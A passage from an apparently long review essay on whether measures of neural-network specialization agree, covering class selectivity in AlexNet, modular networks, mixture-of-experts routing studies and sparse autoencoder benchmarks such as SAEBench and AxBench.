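| Selective response | Being needed for one task | A neuron is active only for dogs, but another neuron does the same job, so ablating either one alone does no harm |
| Narrow attention | Selective response | A head attends only to the first token, whatever the text is about |
| Being needed for one task | Selective response | A neuron tracks the distance from the last line break in every kind of text, but only the components that align tables use it |
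| Structural separation | Being needed for one task | Two halves of a network have no connections between them, and each has learned every task |

These are extreme cases. If the four properties nearly always occurred together in trained networks, using one word for all of them would do little harm. Researchers have partly tested whether they do.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

Even measures of selective response alone can disagree badly. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several of them on AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. Earlier researchers had used different measures and disagreed about whether single units in such networks detect objects. Gale and colleagues ran 721,536 correctly classified pictures through AlexNet and scored 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

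One unit is an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies by some measures and a terrible one by others:

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Butterflies among the 60 pictures that activate the unit most | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | Mean activation for butterflies and for all other pictures | 0.92 |
| Recall at the top-60 threshold | Butterflies above the threshold (59) and all butterflies (1,241) | 0.05 |
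| Maximum informedness | Share of butterflies above the best threshold, minus the share of other pictures above it | 0.82 |
| False alarms at the best threshold | Other pictures as a share of everything above the threshold | Over 0.99, according to the paper |

All this can be true of one unit because only one picture in 581 shows a Monarch. Precision depends only on the top 60 pictures, so it would be the same no matter how weakly the other 1,182 butterfly pictures activated the unit, and 72 of them don't activate it at all.

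A selectivity index of 0.92 means that the unit's average activation is 24 times as high for butterfly pictures as for all other pictures, since (24 − 1)/(24 + 1) = 0.92. Roughly 120,000 pictures of other things activate the unit, but the average for non-butterfly pictures stays low because about 83% of all pictures leave the unit at zero.

An informedness of 0.82 could arise if, for example, 90% of Monarch pictures and 8% of other pictures were above the threshold. That would be 1,117 Monarch pictures and about 57,600 others, so 98% of the pictures above the threshold would not show Monarchs. If half of all pictures showed Monarchs and the two rates stayed the same, 92% of the pictures above the threshold would show Monarchs.

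The paper's figure of over 99% is slightly too high, though this doesn't change the conclusion. Because 72 butterfly pictures don't activate the unit, at most 94% of butterfly pictures can be above any threshold greater than zero. With an informedness of 0.82, at most about 12% of other pictures can then be above it, so false alarms make up at most 98.7% of the pictures above the threshold.

Monarchs are rare among the pictures, which makes the test strict but not unfair. To be right half the time while catching 90% of Monarchs, the unit would have to exclude all but 0.16% of other pictures, and anything called a detector of rare objects has to do roughly that. Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably count as a detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The Monarch unit is selective, but it isn't a detector. They describe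 it as responding to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes, which seems right.

Such disagreements were common. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest index of any hidden unit was 0.94, yet no class supplied more than 11 of the 100 pictures that activated that unit most. Correlations were also calculated among the selectivity index, precision, informedness, and recall at a threshold allowing 5% false alarms. Precision correlated at 0.38 with the selectivity index and 0.30 with recall, and the other correlations were between 0.09 and 0.15.

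These low correlations probably exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Recall at such a strict threshold is close to zero for nearly every unit, which limits its correlations with other measures. Rank correlations would have been a useful check.

The selectivity index can also be high for two classes at once, as with the invented neuron that responds equally to dogs and trucks. This was common in AlexNet. In the last hidden layer, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

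### What people see in the units

Gale and colleagues also compared the measures with human judgement. For each unit, they generated 100 artificial images that activate it strongly, and asked five or six people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. When at least 80% said yes, the researchers checked whether the object people named matched the class of the most activating picture and the class with the highest selectivity index:

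| Layer | Units in which at least 80% saw an object | Match with the most activating picture | Match with the selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| First fully connected layer | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output layer | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

People and both measures nearly always agree on units in the output layer, whose functions are known, but mostly disagree on units in the hidden layers. For one hidden unit, people saw dogs, the picture that activated it most showed a retriever, and the class with the highest index was "monitor". So agreement on units with known functions is a poor guide to agreement on the units researchers want to understand.

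The percentages for hidden layers come from few units, about 11 in the convolutional layer and 63 in the fully connected one. The human test also used its own definition of selectivity. Participants were instructed to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit perfectly selective for stripes would have failed.

Gale and colleagues found similar disagreements in newer networks. Network Dissection, a method that compares where a unit is active in a picture with where an object appears, had labelled many units as bus detectors. For each of these units, at least 40 of the 100 most activating pictures came from classes other than buses. This is weaker evidence than the Monarch result, because a picture labelled as something else may have a bus in the background.

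### Two modules with a controllable connection

Measures of specialization should be easier to compare in a network small enough to control completely. Béna and Goodman (2025) built such networks in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* to test whether structural separation leads to specialized functions. The *Nature Communications* version, which followed a 2021 preprint, uses three measures of functional specialization.

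Each network has two modules. In the main experiment, each module has 25 neurons and receives one handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Ideally, each module would recognize its own digit and send the other module only a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Neurons within a module are fully connected, and the researchers choose the fraction p of possible connections between modules. This fixes the structural modularity Q, a standard measure of how far connections stay within groups:

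$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Q runs from 0, when every possible connection exists, to 0.5, when there are none between the modules.

The three measures all begin by asking how strongly each module is linked to each digit:

- **Probing.** The researchers train a new classifier to identify a digit from one module's activations. High accuracy means a strong link.
- **Ablation.** They train a classifier on both modules together, then ablate one module. A large loss of accuracy on a digit means a strong link.
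- **Correlation.** They compare a module's activations on pairs of inputs that share one digit. If the activations are more alike than for pairs in general, the link is strong.

Each link is rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and the maximum is 1. A module's specialization is its link to the first digit minus its link to the second, and the network's specialization is half the difference between its two modules' values. Suppose a probe of module A is 91% accurate on the first digit and 37% on the second, where guessing gives 10%. The rescaled links are 0.9 and 0.3, so the module's specialization is 0.6. If module B has the opposite pattern, its specialization is −0.6, and the network's is 0.6.

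Networks with Q above 0.4 showed only weak specialization by all three measures. The scores rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum.

The scale of Q partly explains this result. In these networks, a Q of 0.4 leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, although it sounds close to complete separation. Even a Q of 0.49 leaves six, and the message they need to carry could be a single bit. The result is a good reason not to infer specialized functions from a high Q, but it doesn't show that structure hardly matters. Béna and Goodman find a clearer relationship when they plot specialization against p on a logarithmic scale.

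### Do similar trends show convergent validity?

Béna and Goodman take the similar trends as a sign that their measures capture something meaningful. This is only weak evidence of convergent validity, because each module receives only its own digit and, with almost no connections between modules, can carry almost no information about the other digit. Any reasonable measure would give a high specialization score in that case and a lower one once information flows between the modules.

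A measure can show this trend without measuring specialization. The networks' accuracy on the task rises as connections are added, so their error rate is also highest when the modules are nearly separate.

Comparing networks with the same number of connections but different random seeds would give better evidence. If the three metrics measure the same property, a network that scores unusually high on probing should also score unusually high on ablation. Averages plotted against p can't show whether this happens.

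Researchers could also get discriminant evidence from measurements like these. Adding together a module's links with the two digits, instead of subtracting one from the other, gives a score for the total information the module has about them. Researchers could then fill in a Campbell and Fiske matrix with two constructs, specialization and total information, and three methods. Specialization measured by probing should correlate more strongly with specialization measured by ablation than with total information measured by probing.

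The three measures can also agree while missing other kinds of specialization, because they all define it as a module having information about one digit rather than the other. In networks whose modules have separate outputs, one module often made the decisions while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a kind of specialization, but the scores are low because the deciding module needs information about both digits.

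Even within one network, the specialization score depends on when researchers measure it. With many connections between modules, specialization fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the two digits appeared at different times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the other one.

### Important groups and coherent groups

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used two proxies for specialization in ordinary image classifiers, importance and coherence. A group of neurons is important if ablating it lowers accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features. They grouped neurons by their connections or by how their activations correlate, then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

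For one grouping of VGG-16, a large image classifier, the results were as follows. Chance would give about 0.98, and a higher value means that an unusual number of groups beat the random ones:

| Measure | Meant to indicate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy after ablation | Importance | 2.54 |
| Gap between the most and least affected classes | Coherence | 0.49 |
| How strongly one artificial image can activate the whole group | Coherence | 1.72 |
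| How confidently the network classifies that image | Coherence | 1.19 |

The groups were important, but ablating them harmed the classes more evenly than ablating random groups did. Importance is therefore a poor measure of whether a group is needed for one task in particular, since ablating a group that the network needs for every task would cause the greatest loss.

The measures of coherence also disagreed with each other. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups are coherent with respect to features of the input but not classes. This is plausible, but the artificial-image measure isn't independent of how they formed some of the groups, because neurons whose activations rise together should be easy to activate together. In a smaller VGG network, this measure gave 2.34 and 2.67 for groups based on activations, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for groups based on weights. Hod and colleagues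 acknowledge that they can't be sure that importance and coherence are reliably strong indicators of specialization that people can understand.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (August 2026) show more directly that which network looks specialized can depend on the measure. They divided layers of an image classifier into four modules and compared ordinary training, training that concentrated the weights within modules, and training that made the modules compete so that only one was active for each picture.

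Selective response was measured by mutual information, which is how much a picture's class reveals about which module responds most. With four modules, it can be at most 1.39 nats. Being needed was measured by ablating a module and comparing the loss of accuracy on the classes for which it usually responds most with the loss on all other classes.

| Training | Mutual information, second layer | Extra loss on the module's own classes, second layer | The same, third layer |
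|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.036 | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Concentrated weights | 0.049 | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Competing modules | 0.649 | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

In the second layer, competition raised mutual information thirteenfold compared with concentrated weights, but the extra loss was only half as large. The competing modules were therefore the most specialized by mutual information, while the structurally separated ones were the most specialized by extra loss. In the third layer, the competing modules had the largest extra loss.

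Rossigneux and Haroun point out that classes were spread very unevenly among the structurally separated modules. In the second layer, the separated networks had the equivalent of about 2.5 modules with classes of their own, compared with 4.0 in the competing networks. The ablation results also have no error estimates, and ablating a module may mean something different in a network that keeps only one module active at a time. So the reversal may not be robust, but it is a good reason to report both measures.

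### Experts in language models

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain dozens or hundreds of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) found that researchers have no widely accepted way to measure whether these experts specialize.

Falke and colleagues created a case where it is fairly clear how experts should specialize. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Each model had 32 experts and sent each token to four of them, so the experts could be divided evenly, with four for each language. "Routing purity" is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. It ignores tokens that occur in every language, such as digits and punctuation. When they forced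 the more distinctive half of tokens to go to their own language's experts, the model predicted text better than with any learned routing they tried. This supports using the language division as a standard, at least for these models.

*What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) uses "purity" differently, to mean the share of a concept's tokens that go to the same expert. An expert that receives only Thai tokens, but only a tenth of all Thai tokens, is perfectly pure in the earlier sense but contributes little to purity in this one. The two scores differ in the same way as precision and recall.

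In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Athmaram and colleagues found a purity of 0.47 for tokens about religion, compared with 0.19 for generic tokens. When they forced neutral text through the religion experts, religious words were about seven times as likely as when they forced it through random experts, though the generated text hardly changed. So these experts receive religious text and can also raise the probability of religious words.

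Yet removing one of these experts caused no clear, selective harm. It lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing a comparison expert did (95% confidence interval from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less). Athmaram and colleagues call this inconclusive because the model may compensate for one missing expert. We would expect this result if the experts were selective but redundant, but the test may also have been too weak to detect the harm.

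*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measures specialization only by "knockout cost", the increase in the model's loss when an expert is removed. It uses this measure because experts that receive entirely different tokens may still learn similar functions, which is a good argument against relying on routing. Repeating the training data 32 times raised knockout cost by a factor of 1.1 in a model with 16 experts and 2.3 in one with 128. The paper describes this as more specialization and less redundancy. Less redundancy is the safer description, because knockout cost, like Hod and colleagues' importance, is also high for a part that the model needs for everything.

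Comparing the damage to different tasks avoids this problem. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers on a task in which some tokens required adding 7 and others adding 1. Removing the expert that handled most of the +7 tokens lowered accuracy by 0.38 on +7 and 0.06 on +1, averaged over five training runs. Routing and ablation agreed in direction, but the routing score, which would be 1 if experts and operations matched perfectly, averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20. On modular addition, routing was unrelated to the structure of the inputs.

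### What goes into an expert and what comes out

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) separates two kinds of selectivity. Routing specialization measures how far the tokens an expert receives differ from those its whole layer receives. Functional specialization makes the same comparison for the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely. An expert that closes brackets might receive tokens from all sorts of text but always promote the same few symbols, so it should score low on routing specialization and high on functional specialization.

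They grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and computed both scores on a million tokens, with simulated random experts as a baseline. In OLMoE, a small open model, the two scores changed differently across layers. Routing specialization rose early and again in the middle layers, while functional specialization rose sharply in the late layers. However, curves by layer can't show whether individual experts with high routing scores also have high functional scores.

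Herbst and colleagues also found much higher functional scores with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and conclude that late experts perform narrow tasks rather than covering broad domains. Some of this difference is mathematical, because splitting a category into smaller ones can never lower the score, and raises it whenever an expert's preferences within the category differ from the layer's. The 5,000 clusters aren't exactly nested within the 10, but the tendency should be similar. Comparing with random experts corrects for small samples but not for this effect. The gap also widens in late layers, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

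### Five measures on five models

The broadest comparison is probably a May 2026 study by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, which applied five measures to five large models, using nine datasets on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Three of the measures have published values for every model and dataset:

- **Routing specialization** is how far the model departs from using all experts equally on one dataset.
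- **Domain isolation** is how little the pattern of expert use on one dataset resembles the patterns on the others.
- **Effective rank** is meant to capture how varied the combinations of experts are.

The first two should agree if both measure specialization, and the third is supposed to be about something else. These are the correlations between the published values across the nine datasets:

| Model | Routing specialization and domain isolation | Routing specialization and effective rank |
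|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

In four of the five models, routing specialization correlates more strongly with effective rank, which measures a different property, than with the other measure of the same property. These correlations rest on only nine datasets, and the two medical ones have almost identical values, but the formulas help explain the pattern. If a model used all experts equally, every layer would have the same list of shares, so effective rank would be at its minimum and routing specialization would be zero. Both scores rise when layers depart from equal use in different ways.

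Comparing averages between models gives different results. Routing specialization and domain isolation correlate at 0.93, largely because the three Qwen models score higher than the other two on both. Routing specialization and effective rank correlate at −0.54. With only five models, three of them from one family, neither correlation is strong evidence of how the measures are related.

The choice of measure also affects one of the study's conclusions. Wang and colleagues write that training Qwen3-30B to reason step by step strengthened its specialization, since routing specialization is higher in the Thinking version on eight of the nine datasets. But domain isolation is lower in that version on seven of the nine.

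Routing specialization measures concentration. If a model used the same half of its experts, equally often, for every subject, its score would be the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, but its domain isolation would be zero. The average score for Qwen3-30B-Instruct is almost exactly 0.69. Some models may well have experts that they use in every domain. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls a group of such experts a "Standing Committee".

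The other two measures have worse problems. "N-gram expertise" measures how often at least one expert stays active through a run of consecutive tokens, so a model would get a perfect score if one expert were active on every token. The "routing stiffness score" multiplies the router's outputs by random signs and averages the result. The formula as printed has an expected value of zero for any router, so the tiny values reported for trained models may be only sampling noise.

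A measure can be designed so that heavy use of an expert doesn't count as specialization. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares each subject's share of an expert's specialized neurons with that subject's share across all experts. An expert can't be above average for every subject on this measure, no matter how often the router selects it.

### A wrong measure or several constructs?

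When two measures disagree, researchers should first repeat both to check that the disagreement isn't just noise. If it persists, a case with an obvious answer can show whether one measure is wrong for the claim being made. Gale and colleagues point out that a unit active for only one picture in a large class gets a perfect selectivity index for that class. That score is wrong if the claim is that units detect objects. N-gram expertise is wrong in the same way for an expert that is always active.

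In other cases, both measures are valid. Routing purity correctly describes which inputs an expert receives, and ablation can correctly show that the model still works without that expert. These results are compatible, and their combination is the most interesting fact about the expert. Averaging them into one "specialization score" would hide it, so it is better to give the two properties separate names.

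Some of the disagreement over whether experts specialize seems to come from differences in how specialization is measured. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) shows that similar activations lead to similar routing, and finds that patterns of expert use resist human interpretation. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) concludes that individual experts have clear meanings and causal roles, but it studied extremely small experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that an expert may specialize in a fixed collection of unrelated features. Such an expert would have low purity for any subject but could still have a definite role. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, descriptions based on combinations of features scored 0.49 for explaining routing, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on which tokens each expert receives.

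More specific names would prevent much of the confusion:

| What the researcher measured | A name that claims no more |
|---|---|
| Mean response to one class compared with the rest | Class selectivity |
| Entropy of attention weights | Attention breadth |
| Share of an expert's tokens from one subject | Input purity |
| Departure from equal use of experts | Routing concentration |
| Total loss after removing a part | Importance |
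| Loss on one task compared with other tasks | Task-specific importance |
| Connections within and between groups | Structural modularity |

A researcher who wants to call part of a network "specialized" without qualification should show that several measures of selectivity and specialization agree in that network. For attention heads, that would mean measuring entropy, selectivity and task-specific importance on the same heads and reporting all the correlations.

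## Whether scores respond to manipulation and predict outcomes

Two scores can agree because they share a flaw, so researchers also need evidence from outside the scores. They can run a manipulation experiment, in which they either change the property the score is meant to measure and check that the score changes with it, or change the score and look at what else changes. They can also run a prediction study, which tests whether the score predicts something measured separately, such as how well researchers can control a model using its high-scoring parts.

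Changing the property is a better test of validity than changing the score, but researchers have to know how to change the property. Changing the score is much easier if it has a formula that training can optimize. However, this mostly shows what effect whatever the score measures has on the network, and much less about whether the score measures the property it is named after.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

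Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether image classifiers need class-selective neurons. Earlier researchers had mostly ablated single neurons in trained networks, and their results conflicted. Ablating a neuron shows how its removal affects a network that learned to work with it, but not whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Ablation can also miss what redundant neurons do.

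They therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes):

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

Mean selectivity is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. The average excludes the output layer because that layer has to be selective. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For example, with a classification loss of 1.50, a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an α of −1, the total loss is 1.85. Lowering mean selectivity to 0.22 without changing the classification loss would reduce the total to 1.72.

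Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. They used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small pictures, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has ten. These are some of the results of penalizing selectivity:

| Network | Normal selectivity | Selectivity with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.0 points higher |
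| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest setting tested. In ResNet18, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 25% at an α of 5.

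A network could stay selective despite the penalty by spreading its selectivity over several units, so that no single unit responds mainly to dogs but a weighted sum of them does. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity in ResNet18 and ResNet20, and found that the penalty lowered this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same however strong the penalty was. These networks probably still separate the classes near the output, but without needing a unit for each class.

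The penalty may also have changed other things about the networks, so the two extra points for ResNet18 could partly reflect a general benefit of constraining training. A penalty on some unrelated property might have helped too. This matters less for the main conclusion, because networks with very little selectivity in their hidden units still classified pictures almost as well as normal ones. Selectivity in single units is therefore largely unnecessary for performance, at least in convolutional networks on these datasets.

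The index can still be an accurate measure of selectivity even if the network does not need selectivity. The experiment slightly supports the index, because penalizing it also lowered precision, a different measure of selectivity that was not in the loss. The evidence against the index comes from other findings, such as units that score highly for two classes at once. However, the experiment does undermine the inference from "this neuron is selective" to "this neuron matters", which many papers make without testing it.

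### Predictions that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition. They complained that researchers often don't state falsifiable hypotheses, check that a method reflects how the network works, or measure what they could measure. Researchers also often fail to test methods on the people they are supposed to help. Striking pictures make these problems worse because they can make people feel they understand a network even when the pictures are inaccurate. For example, if a neuron responds to random visual noise, a method that generates its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that activate the neuron most.

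They show how to improve a hypothesis in steps:

| Hypothesis | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
| If selectivity is important, networks will contain selective neurons | Such neurons could exist without doing anything important |
| If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy | It doesn't say which pictures should suffer, or by how much |
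| Ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | It still relies on ablation |

The last version has a competing hypothesis, which is that networks rely on combinations of neurons instead. If that is true, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos say that the last version separates necessity from sufficiency, which seems wrong, since they point out in the same article that ablating single neurons can't test sufficiency. It is still a big improvement for anyone validating a score, because "in proportion to their selectivity" is a prediction about the score itself, and a score that was high for the wrong neurons would probably fail.

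A claim such as "interpretable features are useful" also needs to be stated in a form that can be tested. One testable version is that, among autoencoders trained on the same model at the same sparsity, those with higher auto-interpretability scores give better control over what the model writes.

### Eight evaluations of sparse autoencoders

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual standard for a new autoencoder, predicts anything else. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and applied eight evaluations:

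| Evaluation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much predictive ability survives reconstruction |
| Auto-interpretability | How well descriptions predict when latents are active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents detect a concept |
| Absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept has gaps that other latents fill |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about a city but not others |
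| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating latents for gender stops a biased classifier of professions from relying on it |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one class leaves the detection of other classes intact |

Reconstruction quality predicted several of the other metrics poorly. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn general and specific concepts in nested dictionaries, reconstructed slightly worse than the best designs but scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at the usual levels of sparsity. Gated autoencoders did better than "p-anneal" autoencoders on loss recovered but worse on absorption.

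Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on proxy metrics don't reliably lead to better practical performance. Their evidence is weaker for practical performance than for performance on other evaluations. Unlearning and SCR resemble practical tasks, but most of the evaluations are also proxies, and Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests. They also warn against combining the eight evaluations into one score, since users have different priorities and the weights would be arbitrary.

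### Checking the evaluations themselves

Some of these evaluations have since been tested and failed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had also worked on SAEBench, audited six of them, including a newer version of sparse probing. Chanin varied the quality of autoencoders in two ways and checked whether the scores changed accordingly.

The simpler way was to train an autoencoder for longer. With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP both fell during training, which would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse if these scores measure quality. With only ten latents ablated, SCR still fell for two of the four autoencoders. More training doesn't have to improve every property of an autoencoder, but it is hard to defend a score of overall quality that ranks barely trained autoencoders higher.

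Chanin's other test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The quality of an autoencoder is then the similarity between its directions and the true ones. Across 35 trained autoencoders and a few controls, sparse probing had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with this quality, on concepts that the autoencoders could be expected to represent. The other two depended heavily on how many latents they ablated:

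| Evaluation | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

SCR with ten latents ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although its correlation with quality looks acceptable here. On other versions of the artificial data, that correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. TPP correlated better with quality on features that the autoencoders were too small to represent than on features they could represent, so it was probably measuring something other than quality. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

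This weakens the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, since two of their five best results were on SCR and TPP. Their results on absorption and RAVEL are better evidence. Chanin did not audit absorption and could not test RAVEL or auto-interpretability on artificial data because both need real language.

Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the designs with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the best design was different for each seed. When a developer runs such an evaluation once and picks the best variant, the choice therefore depends mostly on the seed.

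### Do interpretable autoencoders steer better?

Steering means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of doing this. For example, a model might have to follow the instruction "Write a poem" while bringing in baseball. A language model then gives the result three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0.

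Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. Autoencoders were not competitive. They also did badly at detecting concepts, where one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

This is strong evidence about autoencoders as tools, but it provides little evidence about their scores. To test the scores, researchers need to compare many autoencoders and see whether those with higher scores steer better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 90 autoencoders across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. It compared auto-interpretability scores with steering scores based on AxBench, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

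The overall tau was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher auto-interpretability score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Within groups of equal sparsity, tau averaged only 0.17 (interval −0.03 to 0.36). It was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and slightly negative among the least sparse. The overall correlation may therefore arise partly because sparser autoencoders tend to do better on both scores. Both scores also depend on language models' judgments, which could raise the correlation, while noise in the steering scores would lower it.

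Most latents steer the model badly, so Wang and colleagues then selected the ones whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33, though some of the increase may come from keeping the group of latents that steered best for each autoencoder. They report that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this selection (tau = −0.07).

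That conclusion doesn't follow, because the −0.07 is the correlation between an autoencoder's interpretability and its percentage gain from selection, not with its steering score afterwards. Suppose selection raises one autoencoder's steering score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable one's from 0.20 to 0.40. Both gain 100%, so interpretability doesn't predict the gain, but the more interpretable autoencoder still has twice the steering score.

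*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) shows that the choice of latents also matters for the comparison with other methods. AxBench had relied on existing descriptions written by language models, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent matched the tag "baseball" if it was active in most posts with that tag and few without it. They kept the 50 best matches that also had a clear effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent.

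With these changes, autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning, but still worse than prompting. However, the procedure picks concepts for which the autoencoder has a good latent. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a good latent for it, so these results are closer to a best case than to typical performance.

Latents chosen only for how well they matched a tag also tended to steer the model towards that tag. A match requires both precision and recall, so it is a stricter test than many auto-interpretability scores. Stricter scores may predict steering better, but a proper test would have to include latents with poor matches too.

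### When a score becomes a training target

If training rewards a score directly, the network may raise the score without changing the property it is meant to measure. Leavitt and Morcos considered whether this could happen to the class selectivity index. A unit gets a perfect score on this index even if it responds to only a few pictures of one class, such as weakly to ten of the 1,000 cats in the CIFAR10 test set and to nothing else.

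Their version of precision is calculated over the 1,000 pictures that activate a unit most, so it would reveal the trick. Only ten pictures activate this unit, so the other 990 have zero activation and come from all ten classes. Precision is then about 0.11, barely above its minimum of 0.10.

For moderate rewards, precision rose along with the index. But in ResNet20, the relationship became less consistent when selectivity was rewarded strongly, and more units stopped responding to most pictures. Leavitt and Morcos think this sparse firing is a likely reason, though they didn't establish it. They did rule it out as the explanation for the loss of accuracy, because accuracy had already dropped by five points while most units still responded to over 80% of pictures. The warning sign is that two measures that had been rising together stop doing so as training rewards one of them more strongly.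 Low precision alone would not have been suspicious, since measures of selectivity often disagree even in ordinary networks.

Sparse autoencoders provide a clearer example. Their training rewards sparsity in the hope that each latent will represent one concept. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for "mammal" and another for "pig", and both are active whenever a text mentions a pig. Training can then lead to feature absorption, in which the "pig" latent also encodes the mammal information and the "mammal" latent stops activating on pigs. This improves sparsity and leaves reconstruction just as good, but anyone who uses the "mammal" latent to find mammals will miss the pigs.

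Karvonen and colleagues measure it with the first letters of words, where the right answer is obvious. A latent for "starts with S" might be active on 95% of such words and silent on an arbitrary 5%. They train a separate classifier to find the direction in the model's activations that represents the letter, then compare how much the main latents for that letter (M) and other latents (A) contribute to it:

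$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

If the main latents contribute 0.5 for the word "snake" and other latents contribute 1.5, the word's absorption is 0.75. Words whose main latents account for the whole letter direction score 0, and the final score is the average over words.

The absorption score is not used in training, so it can detect problems that sparsity and reconstruction miss. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, scores for loss recovered and auto-interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders.

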